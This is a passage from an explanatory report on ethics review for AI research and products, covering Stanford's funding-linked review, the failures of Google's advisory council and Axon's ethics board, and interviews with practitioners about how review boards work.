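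Committees normally assess a project once, before it begins, but some harms appear only later. A bias, for example, may show up only when somebody uses the finished model. The study therefore recommends that researchers write a statement about the effects of their work on society, and that committees review high-risk projects at several stages. They could look again just before publication, then check two or three years later how other people had used the work. This could multiply the time members have to give, and most of them are volunteers.

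The participants disagreed about whether a committee should be able to reject a project because of its likely effects on society. Some thought researchers' statements would reveal a few clear cases where the risk was too great. Others did not want institutions to decide which research was appropriate, and would have required the statements without having the committee judge them. The second option would be of little use to a board meant to prevent harm, since a team could describe a danger accurately and still go ahead.

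The last problem is secrecy in companies. Members of company committees told Petermann and colleagues that their committees often had more staff than university committees and considered a wider range of harms. One member described reviews that continued after publication. Some company committees could halt a project, while others could only make recommendations. But none of these committees included an outsider, and companies often asked the experts they consulted to sign non-disclosure agreements. Company reviews can also protect the company's reputation. The study cites reports that Google, under a review process for "sensitive topics", told researchers in at least three cases to strike a more positive tone and remove references to its products.

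The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that companies publish their criteria and procedures, report how many projects they approve, change and reject, and put outsiders on their committees. It found no company laboratory that had released its policies and criteria for ethical review. This seems slightly inconsistent with Facebook's 2016 article, although that article described a process rather than publishing the policy itself.

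Its remaining advice is that funders, conferences and journals should reward researchers who think about harm. UKRI's *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research* reports that Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council, which funded the study, built the recommendations into its Responsible AI programme.

### Stanford's condition for funding

A group at Stanford University found a way to make review compulsory without a new law. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the Ethics and Society Review, which they set up with a university institute that funds AI research. The institute doesn't release a grant until the researchers have completed the review, which works as follows:

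1. The researchers add a statement to their grant application. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will design the project to reduce them.
2. The institute judges the applications on merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to the review panel.
3. At least two members of the panel read each application, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
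4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects. It clears some applications and asks other researchers to respond to its comments.
5. The researchers and the panel exchange replies, or meet, until they agree on a plan. As a last resort, the panel can recommend that the institute refuse the grant.
6. The institute receives the recommendation and makes the final decision.

The organisers ask for specific measures in the second half of the statement because, in early versions, researchers tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

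The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. In one large project, researchers wanted to build AI tutors. The panel worried that schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and that software rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equality.

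Another team was working on a noninvasive way to detect stress at work. The researchers recognised that an oppressive employer could use it for surveillance, but at first they offered only general assurances about privacy. After a discussion with the panel, they agreed to explain the importance of their privacy protections in every paper they published, and the panel accepted this. The safeguard seems weak, since an employer who wants to monitor staff can leave the protections out, but a university panel has little control over what companies do with published research.

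Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind the 35 smaller grants and got answers from 23 projects. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, though 37 per cent of those the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if they had to. Fifty-eight per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project, but because there were so few respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval given by Stanford University is wide, at 37 to 77 per cent.

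The interviews were less encouraging. Of the 16 researchers, four named a concrete change they had made, including one who had reconsidered the main research question. Six expected the review to affect their work later, and five thought it had changed nothing. Several wanted more guidance, and one medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped with the hardest part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

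There is better evidence that the panel identified ethical issues, since it raised new ones in 26 of the 35 smaller projects. But nobody measured whether the projects did less harm as a result. Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the review they were evaluating, acknowledge that they did not know the researchers' prior attitudes and that a few researchers had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review.

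The review has since grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) submission to the National Science Foundation. Reviewers and researchers identified bias as a risk in 80 per cent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. These figures show which risks people discussed, but they do not measure how much harm the discussions prevented.

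A more encouraging case in the submission involved a team developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The examples in the statement form led the researchers to realise that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel found their first precautions inadequate. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was not good enough, and asked the panel for help. The panel began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. A committee bound by the Common Rule would not normally consider this kind of danger.

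Other funders could do the same. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union reviewed the ethics of every proposal it was considering for funding in its research programme. Applicants completed a checklist, and outside experts screened proposals that raised ethical issues. But many funders ask mainly about a project's benefits. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that this gives applicants little incentive to mention possible harm.

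In a 2022 article, Srikumar and colleagues call for more experiments of this sort. They want AI researchers to coordinate in testing different forms of ethics review, study their effects, and give people from varied backgrounds a chance to share what they learn and shape common norms. They don't settle on a single model, which seems wise given how little anyone knew about the results.

Some of the experiments have taken place at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest in AI, asked authors for statements on societal impact in 2020, and the following year it rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others conditionally. Research on the effects has been slower. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies examined single rounds of review or ethical practice in general, but not whether review changes research.

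### How well the comparison fits a company

A research ethics committee gets much of its power from outside the institution it serves. A university could lose federal money if it let its scientists ignore the committee, whereas a company normally faces no such penalty for ignoring its own ethics board. The Stanford review shows that a funder can apply the pressure instead, but that funder was not planning to sell the results of the research.

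Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make review a condition for hiring staff or interns. A company that trains large AI models could do the same with computing time. This would give an ethics board power over project teams, which need both, but much less power over the executives who allocate these resources and who may be pressing for a release.

The law can subject profit-making companies to outside review. American drug companies need a research ethics committee's approval before they test a new medicine on people, even if they pay for the trial themselves. An AI company's ethics board is weaker because usually only the company itself requires the board's approval, and it can drop that requirement.

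Another difficulty is that AI products can harm people who never agreed to take part. Suppose 200 volunteers sign up for a drug trial. The committee knows who will bear most of the risk, so it can make sure that doctors explain the dangers to all of them, exclude anyone who is too frail and let people leave when they like. But if an AI company releases a model that makes fraud easier, the victims will be strangers who never heard of the release and had no chance to refuse. An ethics board can't ask for their consent, so it has to estimate how many people the model might hurt, and how badly, and then decide on their behalf whether the benefits are worth it.

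Research ethics gives only limited help with that decision. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, requires researchers to weigh predictable risks against benefits, but the Ada Lovelace Institute finds it unclear about which risks are acceptable. The Belmont principles may offer more help than the Common Rule's restrictions might suggest. Calo reads the principle of beneficence as covering harm to society as well as to study participants. A board could also use the principle of justice to ask whether one group bears the risks while another gets the benefits.

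AI products may also need oversight for longer than studies do. American committees retain some control over a study while it runs, since researchers must seek approval again if they change the design, and approval can expire after a few years. But a study eventually ends, and a product may stay in use for much longer, while engineers update it and customers find uses that nobody had considered. A board that approved the product only once would soon be relying on old information.

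*Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that even ordinary research should be reviewed after a study as well as before it, partly because some researchers treat prior approval as a hurdle to clear. A company may be better placed than a university to do this, because it can monitor how people use a model that runs on its own servers and withdraw it if necessary. It can't do this for copies that others have downloaded.

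Research ethics committees are also a less proven model than their long history might suggest. Researchers have complained for years that they are slow, inconsistent and preoccupied with forms, and some of the practitioners Hadley and colleagues interviewed had similar complaints. How to tell whether a committee is effective is still an open question, and an agenda from HHS, the American health department, lists talks on assessing effectiveness through accreditation, peer review and checks after approval. A committee can follow its procedures perfectly and still protect nobody, so copying those procedures does not show that a company's products are safer.

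Defenders of the model can fairly answer part of this criticism by saying that nobody proposed to copy the committees exactly. Calo thought academic review unsuitable for companies, which have to work quickly, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. The useful part is the routine, in which a team describes the possible harms before it starts, people from other fields question the plan, and somebody records the decision and the reasons. This routine doesn't depend on having identifiable participants. A committee can also consider effects on society. Microsoft Research adopted this broader view in a programme it established in 2013, and the Stanford panel was designed to take it too.

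Defenders of the model can also reply that legal backing may come later. British hospitals had informal research ethics committees from about 1966, but these had no formal basis until 1991. The Declaration of Helsinki came partly from doctors who wanted to regulate themselves before governments regulated them. An ethics board could likewise develop workable procedures that lawmakers later make compulsory. Calo imagined that regulators might give companies some protection from enforcement if their review was sufficiently strong and open.

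That history is encouraging, but medicine had advantages that AI lacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's argument that doctors have common aims, established professional norms and duties to their patients, with legal and professional bodies to hold them to account. An engineer at an AI company has no comparable duty to a stranger who loses money to a fraud. Until the law creates such a duty or makes review compulsory, a board will be able to stop a project only if the company lets it.

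## What went wrong with the boards at Google and Axon?

Writers on ethics boards often mention Google and Axon together, but the two companies' boards went wrong in different ways. Google closed its council after nine days, before it had met. Axon's board worked for four years and influenced several products, until most of its members resigned over a plan to put Tasers on drones. Neither company gave its outside board the power to stop a project.

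### Nine days at Google

Walker (2019), a senior Google executive, announced the company's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. The council was to consider hard questions that arose under Google's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. It was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

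The council had eight members, who worked in the United States, Britain, South Africa and Hong Kong, according to their biographies (Google, 2019). They included the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and a former American diplomat.

Two appointments to Google's AI ethics council caused trouble. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had already protested against supplying the US Air Force with AI for drone images. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that took a hard line on immigration and had argued against protecting LGBTQ rights. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) describes a letter in which protesters argued that James's views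 conflicted with Google's stated values, and that such a project should put representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of decisions.

Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying that this was not "the right forum" for such work. By the afternoon of 1 April, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed the letter, and the number of employees later rose to nearly 2,500. The signatories wanted Google to remove James. On 4 April, Google instead ended the council, saying in a note added to its announcement that the council could not function as intended "in the current environment".

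Bryson (2019) defended the council in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*. Its members were going to spend a whole day, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them, testing the company's draft policy on face recognition. Google staff told Bryson they had looked for people from a wide range of backgrounds who knew things the company didn't, would say exactly what they thought, and would listen and change their minds. By these criteria, an outspoken conservative could be a sensible choice.

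Bryson thought that because the council never met, everyone would be less safe, including the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf people had attacked it. That may be true, but nobody knows what the members would have said about the policy or whether Google would have listened.

Google could have prepared better. Its announcement did not explain how it had chosen the members, and Bryson describes learning who the others were from an email late in the process. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected opinions from about a dozen experts. One of them, Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, called it a huge mistake not to tell members whom they would be working with.

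Other critics were more concerned with the council's powers than its membership. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Strategic Finance's *The “Don’t Be Evil” Company*, called a seat on it "an unpaid, toothless position". Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told MIT Technology Review that four meetings a year were unlikely to change the course of research or product development. Sam Gregory, of the human rights organisation Witness, wanted a group with the authority to reject projects. Biddle and colleagues later used the council as their main example of a symbolic ethics office, because Google's developers would have been free to ignore it.

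Bryson replied that the council was a group of people who would think differently from Google's own staff, not an ethics board, and that nobody had meant it to control Google. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought Google had promised more. But Google had presented the council as a complement to the internal bodies that applied its ethical charter, so it is not surprising that people judged it as an ethics board.

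### Axon's board at work

Axon set up its board in 2018 to advise on new AI products for the police, not to approve them. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes in unusual detail how it worked. The board then had eleven members, with experience in computer science, privacy, civil liberties, policing and public policy. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings, for a total of up to $15,000 a year plus travel expenses. Some members turned down the meeting fees or gave them to charity.

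Axon's full board met three times between April 2018 and April 2019, usually for two days, and the company's chief executive, Rick Smith, attended regularly. Google had planned more meetings for its council, but Axon's board also set up a smaller group on face recognition that talked by phone between meetings. The board had staff support from the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, which wrote the agendas and helped to prepare material. Axon gave the centre $20,000 towards its costs, and the centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a member of the board.

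Axon also made the board several written promises. Before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, it would discuss the product with the board. It would explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how people might misuse them. Axon employees with concerns could contact a designated board member. In return, members signed limited non-disclosure agreements, which barred them from discussing a product until Axon made it public, or at all if Axon dropped it.

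The arrangement took some time to work well. At first, Axon's presentations left little time for discussion in meetings, and the board once learned about a product shortly before it had to discuss it. Axon then began to send briefings and short videos in advance. The board advised other boards to get involved before a company starts designing a product, because changes become expensive later.

The 2019 report concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to use on police body cameras. It worked poorly in real conditions and made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. The board asked Axon not to develop products that match faces to a database. On the day the report came out, the Policing Project announced in *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) that Axon had agreed.

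This is probably the best-known evidence that an advisory board can matter, but it is weaker than it looks. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product, so the company gave up an option, not a product it was about to sell. According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*, the commitment also depended on the state of the technology at the time.

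A less famous case is more convincing because it involved a product that Axon did intend to sell. In 2020, Axon announced Fleet 3, a video system for police cars and its first product that could read licence plates. The Policing Project reports that, after several meetings, the company agreed to adopt nearly all of the board's recommendations for it. Members also credited the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. These accounts come from the board and the centre that staffed it, which had some reason to think well of their own work. But the members repeated the claims about face recognition and the social media tool in their resignation letter, when they had little reason to flatter Axon.

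### The Taser drones

In 2021, Axon told its ethics board that it was planning Project ION, a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes what followed. All nine board members who resigned are among its authors, so it presents their side, though it also sets out the arguments in favour of the drone.

A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so police officers who face an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could carry the Taser closer while the officers kept their distance, which might save the person's life. The board considered this the most persuasive use and agreed to study it. It rejected other uses, and several members ruled out border patrols and crowd control at protests from the start.

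The board worked on the question for more than a year. Instead of debating armed drones in general, it designed a pilot programme with the strictest safeguards it thought necessary, and then considered whether even that programme should go ahead. For example:

- A human would always control the weapon, and it would stay locked until a supervisor had confirmed that firing it was lawful.
- Police forces would need approval from lawmakers before they could use it.
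- The public would be able to see video of each use.
- Axon would be able to disable the drones of any customer that misused them.

Some members worried that easier access to Tasers would lead the police to use force more often. Axon paid for a review of the research, which found only three studies that measured cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, the use of force rose by 10 per cent after officers received Tasers, and they did not use their guns less. A British study found that officers used force 23 per cent more often on shifts with Tasers, although the more aggressive officers may have been the first to volunteer for Taser training. In a Las Vegas training exercise, officers used Tasers in place of similar or more serious force, but they were in no real danger. None of the studies involved drones.

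Members also worried that officers would find it easier to hurt someone who was only a figure on a screen. But American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the previous year, and the whole board took the possible benefit seriously. In May 2022, it voted eight to four against the pilot, even assuming that Axon would adopt every safeguard. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, and they began writing a public report to explain their reasons.

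They didn't have time to finish it. Less than three weeks after the vote, and within ten days of the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The company would install them in schools and other public places, along with live-streaming cameras. The board had never considered this use, and it had warned Axon for years against constant surveillance. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman recalls having "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, a step Axon's own principles required.

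Nine members resigned on 6 June, four days after the announcement. Accounts of the board's size differ. Schuett and colleagues give eleven members, Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives thirteen, and the former members give twelve. Twelve is the most likely, since it matches the vote of eight to four.

In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine members who resigned objected that Axon had rushed ahead with a far more sweeping plan and broken its promise to consult them. People sometimes describe this as a case of a company overruling its ethics board, but the members wrote that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. The vote on the pilot supports their account, since only eight members had opposed it and at least one of the nine who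 resigned must therefore have voted for it.

Axon paused the project and said it had wanted to start a conversation. But in April 2023, Axon still described weapons on robots as a long-term opportunity on its website, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. The company told shareholders it had not supplied Taser drones to anyone and would never build lethal ones. It also estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of fatal shootings, but did not share its analysis when The Markup asked. If the estimate is roughly right, the pilot the board rejected might have saved many lives, which helps to explain why four members voted for it.

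### The successor council

In September 2022, Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Its remit is narrower than the old board's. According to Schuett and colleagues, it comments on only some of Axon's products and focuses mainly on ethics and racial equality. Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it.

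A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council or copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. The old board's reports and recommendations appeared to be gone from the site too. Axon declined to make council members available for interviews and did not directly answer when asked whether they were advising on the drones. The new council may have given excellent advice in private, but outsiders could not tell, and it could fail without their noticing. People could learn from the old board's failure because that board had been more open.

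### Resignation and publicity

Axon's board shows what an advisory body can achieve by making its objections public. The board's year of careful study and clear majority vote did not stop Axon from announcing the drones, but the company paused the project within days of nine members resigning. The members were well-known lawyers, researchers and campaigners, and their departure made news when Axon was already facing criticism. Some shareholders later objected too, including the Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes alternatives to violence. It proposed that Axon stop developing the drones, partly because the company had not sought meaningful advice from its board.

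Resignation is a drastic way to apply pressure because members can use it only once. The nine had valued their position partly because it let them see what Axon was considering making. By resigning, they lost that access and any influence over later versions of the drone. They also left Axon free to design a successor board with weaker terms. A credible threat to resign might have achieved more than resigning did, but Friedman's pleas suggest that Smith either did not expect the members to leave or was willing to lose them.

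Members also need to be free to explain why they are leaving. Axon's non-disclosure agreements let the nine discuss what the company had already made public, which included the drones after Smith's announcement. Their later report still left out any product information that Axon had not disclosed. If a company keeps a dangerous product secret, a member who resigns over it may be able to say little more than that they disagreed. A board could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that it may publish its advice, as Axon's board had done for the drone.

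At Google, publicity worked against the council. One member withdrew, but most of the pressure came from employees, whom a company can't easily replace. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that the episode showed that direct organising works. The organising removed James, but it also removed every other member, and as far as outsiders could see, it didn't change Google's draft policy on face recognition.

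### Who should be on a board?

The dispute over Google's council was about who gets to speak for the people a technology affects. Gupta and Heath raised a version of this question in a 2020 article, arguing that groups writing global rules for AI drew most of their members and ideas from a few regions, especially North America and north-western Europe. Words such as "fairness" and "privacy" mean different things in different places, so rules written in one region may work badly in another.

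One of their examples was Facebook's slow response to misinformation in Myanmar, which contributed to human rights abuses. An assessment Facebook paid for found that its content rules did not take enough account of the country's politics and society. Another example was UNICEF's expert advisory group on AI and children, which had no representatives from Africa, Asia or the Middle East, where most of the world's children live.

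The examples show that important groups can be missing, but they don't show that adding those groups to an advisory board would have solved the problem. Facebook could have had an adviser from Myanmar and still employed too few people who could read the posts. Google's council also shows that geography is only one kind of representation. Unlike many such groups, it had members working in Africa and Asia, yet thousands of employees thought it failed the people most at risk.

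Members of Axon's board acknowledged that it was mostly American, although the company sold body cameras in Britain, Sweden, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. About 40 civil rights groups raised a more serious objection in April 2018. They wrote to the new board that its work would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities, including survivors of police violence and mass imprisonment. Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join, but most declined, some because of the non-disclosure agreements.

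The people with the best reasons to distrust a company may refuse to join its board, because their presence could make the company look more trustworthy than it is. Each refusal makes the board less representative, which gives the next person another reason to refuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, signed the 2018 letter, but one of its senior lawyers later served on Axon's board and was among the nine who resigned. So the distrust need not be permanent, although in this case it turned out to be justified.

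A board also needs expertise. The philosopher Patrick Lin complained that Google's council had only one philosopher and compared it to a council on AI law with only one lawyer. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted companies to seek out people who are experts on their own experience and to pay communities for reviewing products. Both requests are reasonable, but a small board has few seats to divide between them. Axon's board wanted to broaden its membership without becoming "unworkable".

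Axon's experience suggests that such varied members can agree. Its board included people from both law enforcement and civil liberties, and all of them supported the 2019 report. In 2022, they disagreed about the pilot but still produced a clear recommendation with detailed safeguards. They had time, staff and a specific product to discuss, while Google's members had none of these when the public began to judge them.

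Google's critics objected to James because they believed she opposed the rights of some of the people the council was supposed to protect, and that a seat on it would lend her views Google's authority. They did not fear that the council would be unable to reach a consensus, so more meetings would not have answered their objection. Google could have consulted its staff before it made the appointments, or accepted the anger and defended its choice, but it did neither.

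### Which explanation fits?

Google's choice of the wrong members best explains why its council ended. The protest was about James and, to a lesser extent, Gibbens, and Google dissolved the council within days. Membership does not explain what went wrong at Axon. Civil rights groups objected to the makeup of its board in 2018, but the board then worked for four years, and its members' independence was one of its strengths in 2022.

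Google's council closed before it gave any advice, so its lack of authority cannot have caused the closure. The critics may well have been right that Google would have ignored its recommendations, but they were predicting this from the council's design. At Axon, the lack of authority clearly mattered, since a board with a veto could have blocked the drone's development. The same board had influenced Fleet 3 without a veto, but its weak powers left it dependent on Axon's goodwill, which lasted until the chief executive wanted something badly enough to disregard the board.

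Companies still set up councils on similar terms. When OpenAI created a council of outside experts on well-being in October 2025, it said it would remain responsible for its decisions.

Axon's failure to consult its board best explains the resignations there. The members had accepted defeats before, but they left when the company bypassed them. Google also consulted poorly, though the people it should have consulted were its own employees and the council's prospective members. Although a promise to consult is weaker than a veto, it gives a board the chance to find problems early, and a company that breaks it gives the members a clear reason to resign. Axon's promise was in writing, but breaking it carried no automatic consequence.

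Commercial pressure is harder to judge. The writer Adam Greenfield told MIT Technology Review that no recommendation from such a panel would stand in the way of market demand. Calo said after resigning from Axon's board that commercial demands can easily override ethics because ethics is not legally binding. The nine members who resigned wrote that Axon's announcement struck many of them as "trading on the tragedy" of recent shootings, and the company was aiming for $2 billion in annual revenue by 2025.

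But Axon had little prospect of quick sales, since it had no drone to sell and said it was still at an early stage. Smith had described a Taser drone saving a daycare centre from a gunman in a 2019 book, three years before the announcement. He may simply have believed in the idea. An ethics board could find it harder to restrain a chief executive who believes a product will save children's lives than one who only wants to make money.

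The pressure on Google seems to have been political. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have appointed James and Gibbens to appease critics on the right, and noted that Google's chief executive met President Trump at about the same time. There is no direct evidence of this motive, and the motive is compatible with Google's stated wish for varied opinions.

Schuett and colleagues take what happened at Google and Axon as evidence that ethics boards are hard to design. Calo concludes that boards in general have limits and that law has to be the backstop. Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project, likewise thought it a problem that society relies on companies to set up boards to deal with the harms of their own products. Calo and Isaacs had both worked closely with one of the best-documented ethics boards of its time, so their doubts deserve some weight.

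### The failures nobody hears about

Cases like these are a poor basis for estimating how often ethics boards fail. People know about Google's council because the company announced it with famous names, and about Axon's board because its members published reports and resigned together. A company can dissolve an internal committee without telling anyone, and a board that approves everything attracts little attention because its members have no reason to resign.

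The public is also least likely to learn about the cases in which early advice worked best. Under Axon's agreements, if the board persuaded the company to abandon a product before anyone had heard of it, members could not reveal what the product was. To find out what boards normally do, researchers have to ask people who work with ordinary boards.

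## What do people who work with review boards report?

Most practitioners researchers have interviewed think review boards are a good idea. Some boards in health care and finance can stop an algorithm before anyone uses it. Ethics staff in technology companies usually have less power and depend on executives and product teams whose main aim is to release products. People in all these fields find it hard to tell whether their work prevents harm.

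### Whom the researchers asked

Hadley and colleagues give the most detailed account of ordinary boards. They contacted 35 people and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023. Eight worked in industry and the rest at universities, government bodies and nonprofit organisations. The researchers looked for people who do technical work with AI, because they thought executives and marketing staff might know about governance without having practised it. But an engineer who submits models to a board may not know why the executives set it up or what they did with its advice.

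For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, researchers interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023. The interviewees worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, mostly as engineers or product managers. The study covers ethics staff rather than boards, but it examines whether their work changes products, which is the most important question about either.

Two other sets of interviews are less directly about boards. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies assess whether their AI is trustworthy. It draws on interviews with 15 people in Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose jobs ranged from data analysis to customer support. The older set, from December 2019 to July 2020, is about what makes staff follow a company's AI principles. The 49 interviewees worked with AI at 24 financial organisations in 11 countries.

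Interviews like these can show what arrangements exist and how they can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how common any arrangement or problem is. All four samples are small. The researchers found participants through professional networks, conferences, social media and recommendations from other participants, so people with a strong interest in AI ethics were probably more likely to be included. If 13 of 17 participants mention a problem, we can't conclude that three quarters of all practitioners have it.

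The interviews also record what people believe about their organisations, which may differ from what the organisations do. Nobody compared organisations that have boards with similar ones that don't. A hospital with a careful board might have used AI carefully anyway, so even a very positive account of the board could not show that it had reduced harm.

### Eight boards

The eight review boards that Hadley and colleagues describe differed in almost every respect:

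| Sector | What the board reviews | When it works | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects, according to their risk | Quarterly | No power to decide |
| Technology | Documentation | Before releases | No power to decide |
| Health | Everything | Before releases | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Monthly | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | Monthly, with other reviews in members' own time and before releases | The co-chairs decide |
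| Health | Whatever developers ask it to review | In members' own time | No power to decide |
| Finance | Everything, according to its risk | In members' own time | Consensus |
| Finance | Everything, according to its risk | In members' own time | Consensus |

All five boards that could stop a tool were in health or finance. These sectors already had strict rules and routinely checked things before use, so it is not surprising that they gave their boards more power. But only one board came from government and one from technology, and a second technology company might have looked quite different.

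The power to stop a tool is more useful if the board reviews every tool. Four of the boards had that power and reviewed every tool. One health board, made up of clinicians, reviewed a tool only when its developers asked. Such a board can help conscientious teams, though developers in a hurry can avoid it. A board that reviews only documentation depends on developers to describe their work fully and honestly.

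The voting rule matters too. Requiring a unanimous vote to approve a tool is very strict, because one doubtful member can block the release. If the vote must be unanimous to reject a tool, one enthusiast can block the rejection of a bad one.

Review times varied widely. At one financial organisation, approving a low-risk model could be almost instant, while approving a complex one took two weeks to a month. At one health organisation, a tool for a setting with electronic health records could take more than a year to get through several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. A technology company that releases a new version every few weeks could hardly wait that long, but a slow review may be reasonable for a tool that helps decide who gets treatment.

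Several boards had found ways to save time. Two boards with at least 12 members each assigned every review to a group of three or four. Another used to require all developers to present their reports in person, but the meetings became too hard to schedule, so members now read the reports in their own time. This is more convenient, but a member is probably more likely to miss a problem that another would have raised in discussion.

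Five boards relied on volunteers, while the other three made membership part of somebody's job. Two participants had more volunteers than they needed. Another struggled to get volunteers' reviews on time because their main jobs came first. The members were mostly specialists, such as lawyers, privacy experts, statisticians, clinicians and the officers who check banks' models. Hadley and colleagues list no patients or customers on any of the boards, although the government board included people from industry and nonprofit organisations. These boards seem better equipped to notice a statistical error than to learn how a tool affects people whose lives differ from the members' own.

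Four participants said their organisation had one person with the authority to approve algorithms, and three of those organisations had a board as well. A single person can decide quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible. But that person may have too much work, know too little about some fields or have a conflict of interest, and the arrangement may collapse when they leave. Participants generally preferred a committee. In the older interviews with financial companies, about three quarters of participants said a group was responsible for the AI principles, and some wanted a group because the decisions were hard.

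Of the nine participants without a board, seven thought that one would be promising for their organisation, and one disagreed because their organisation was small. Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organisation. Their evidence doesn't support this very well, because nobody measured whether the tools became safer. It shows only that practitioners like boards and that some organisations use them.

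The case against relying on research ethics committees alone is stronger, because it depends on what those committees are allowed to do. Six participants mentioned limits of this kind, such as the exemption of many data projects, and nobody thought the committees were enough. (In their discussion, Hadley and colleagues attribute these criticisms to more than half of the participants, which doesn't match their own count.)

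### Money and authority

The most common difficulty, mentioned by 13 of the 17 participants, was a conflict between responsible AI and profit. Seven said people thought governance lost money because it slowed development. Three said that fast release was a higher priority than ethics. The next most common difficulties, with seven mentions each, were teaching staff about the rules, adding bureaucracy, monitoring tools after release and dealing with suppliers.

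Suppliers are a problem because an organisation may buy a tool without learning how it works. A board can ask its own engineers for test results, but a supplier may have nothing in a standard form to show it, and participants did not know who would be liable if a purchased tool hurt someone. Ten of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed similarly said they had to take other companies' compliance on trust. A board that carefully reviews its own company's products may therefore miss a large part of the AI the company uses.

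Six of the 15 also saw a conflict between fairness and profit. A senior data analyst said that in businesses such as insurance, analysts choosing which customer facts a model will use can offer senior managers several versions, some fairer and some more profitable. The managers then choose mainly by their financial targets. A board that only looked for bias would add little here, since the managers already know about it. To make a difference, the board would need the power to reject the most profitable version.

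Technology workers described the same gap between finding a problem and fixing it. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics*, ethics staff have much more control over measurement than over what the company does with the results, because measuring seldom interferes with other people's plans. One team managed to add a fairness measure to its company's system for testing product changes. Engineers could then see whether a change made the product less fair, but they were free to release it anyway.

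In another case, an ethics team thought people might misuse a new generative AI product, and wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because it considered the ability to handle those requests an exciting feature to sell. The two teams eventually agreed on stricter limits elsewhere in the product, but didn't change the disputed feature, which worried the ethics team most.

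Written procedures did not always help. One scientist worked at a company with well-defined ethical guidelines and a formal release process. After joining the preparations for a major launch, the scientist learned that it was three months away and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". Staff at more than one company said they had known before release about problems that later dominated the news. In some of these cases, the product team had different priorities. In others, people had argued about how much risk was acceptable and thought they would learn more by watching how the public used the product.

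The second reason can be legitimate, since some problems appear only in use and a company can release a product to a small group first. But people outside the company bear part of the risk, and they have no say in how much risk is acceptable.

Some ethics staff did not want more authority. They saw their job as providing information, and thought product managers should make the final decision because managers also had to consider a product's cost and usefulness. This division of labour is sensible if managers weigh the information fairly, but it leaves the person under pressure to release a product in charge of judging its dangers.

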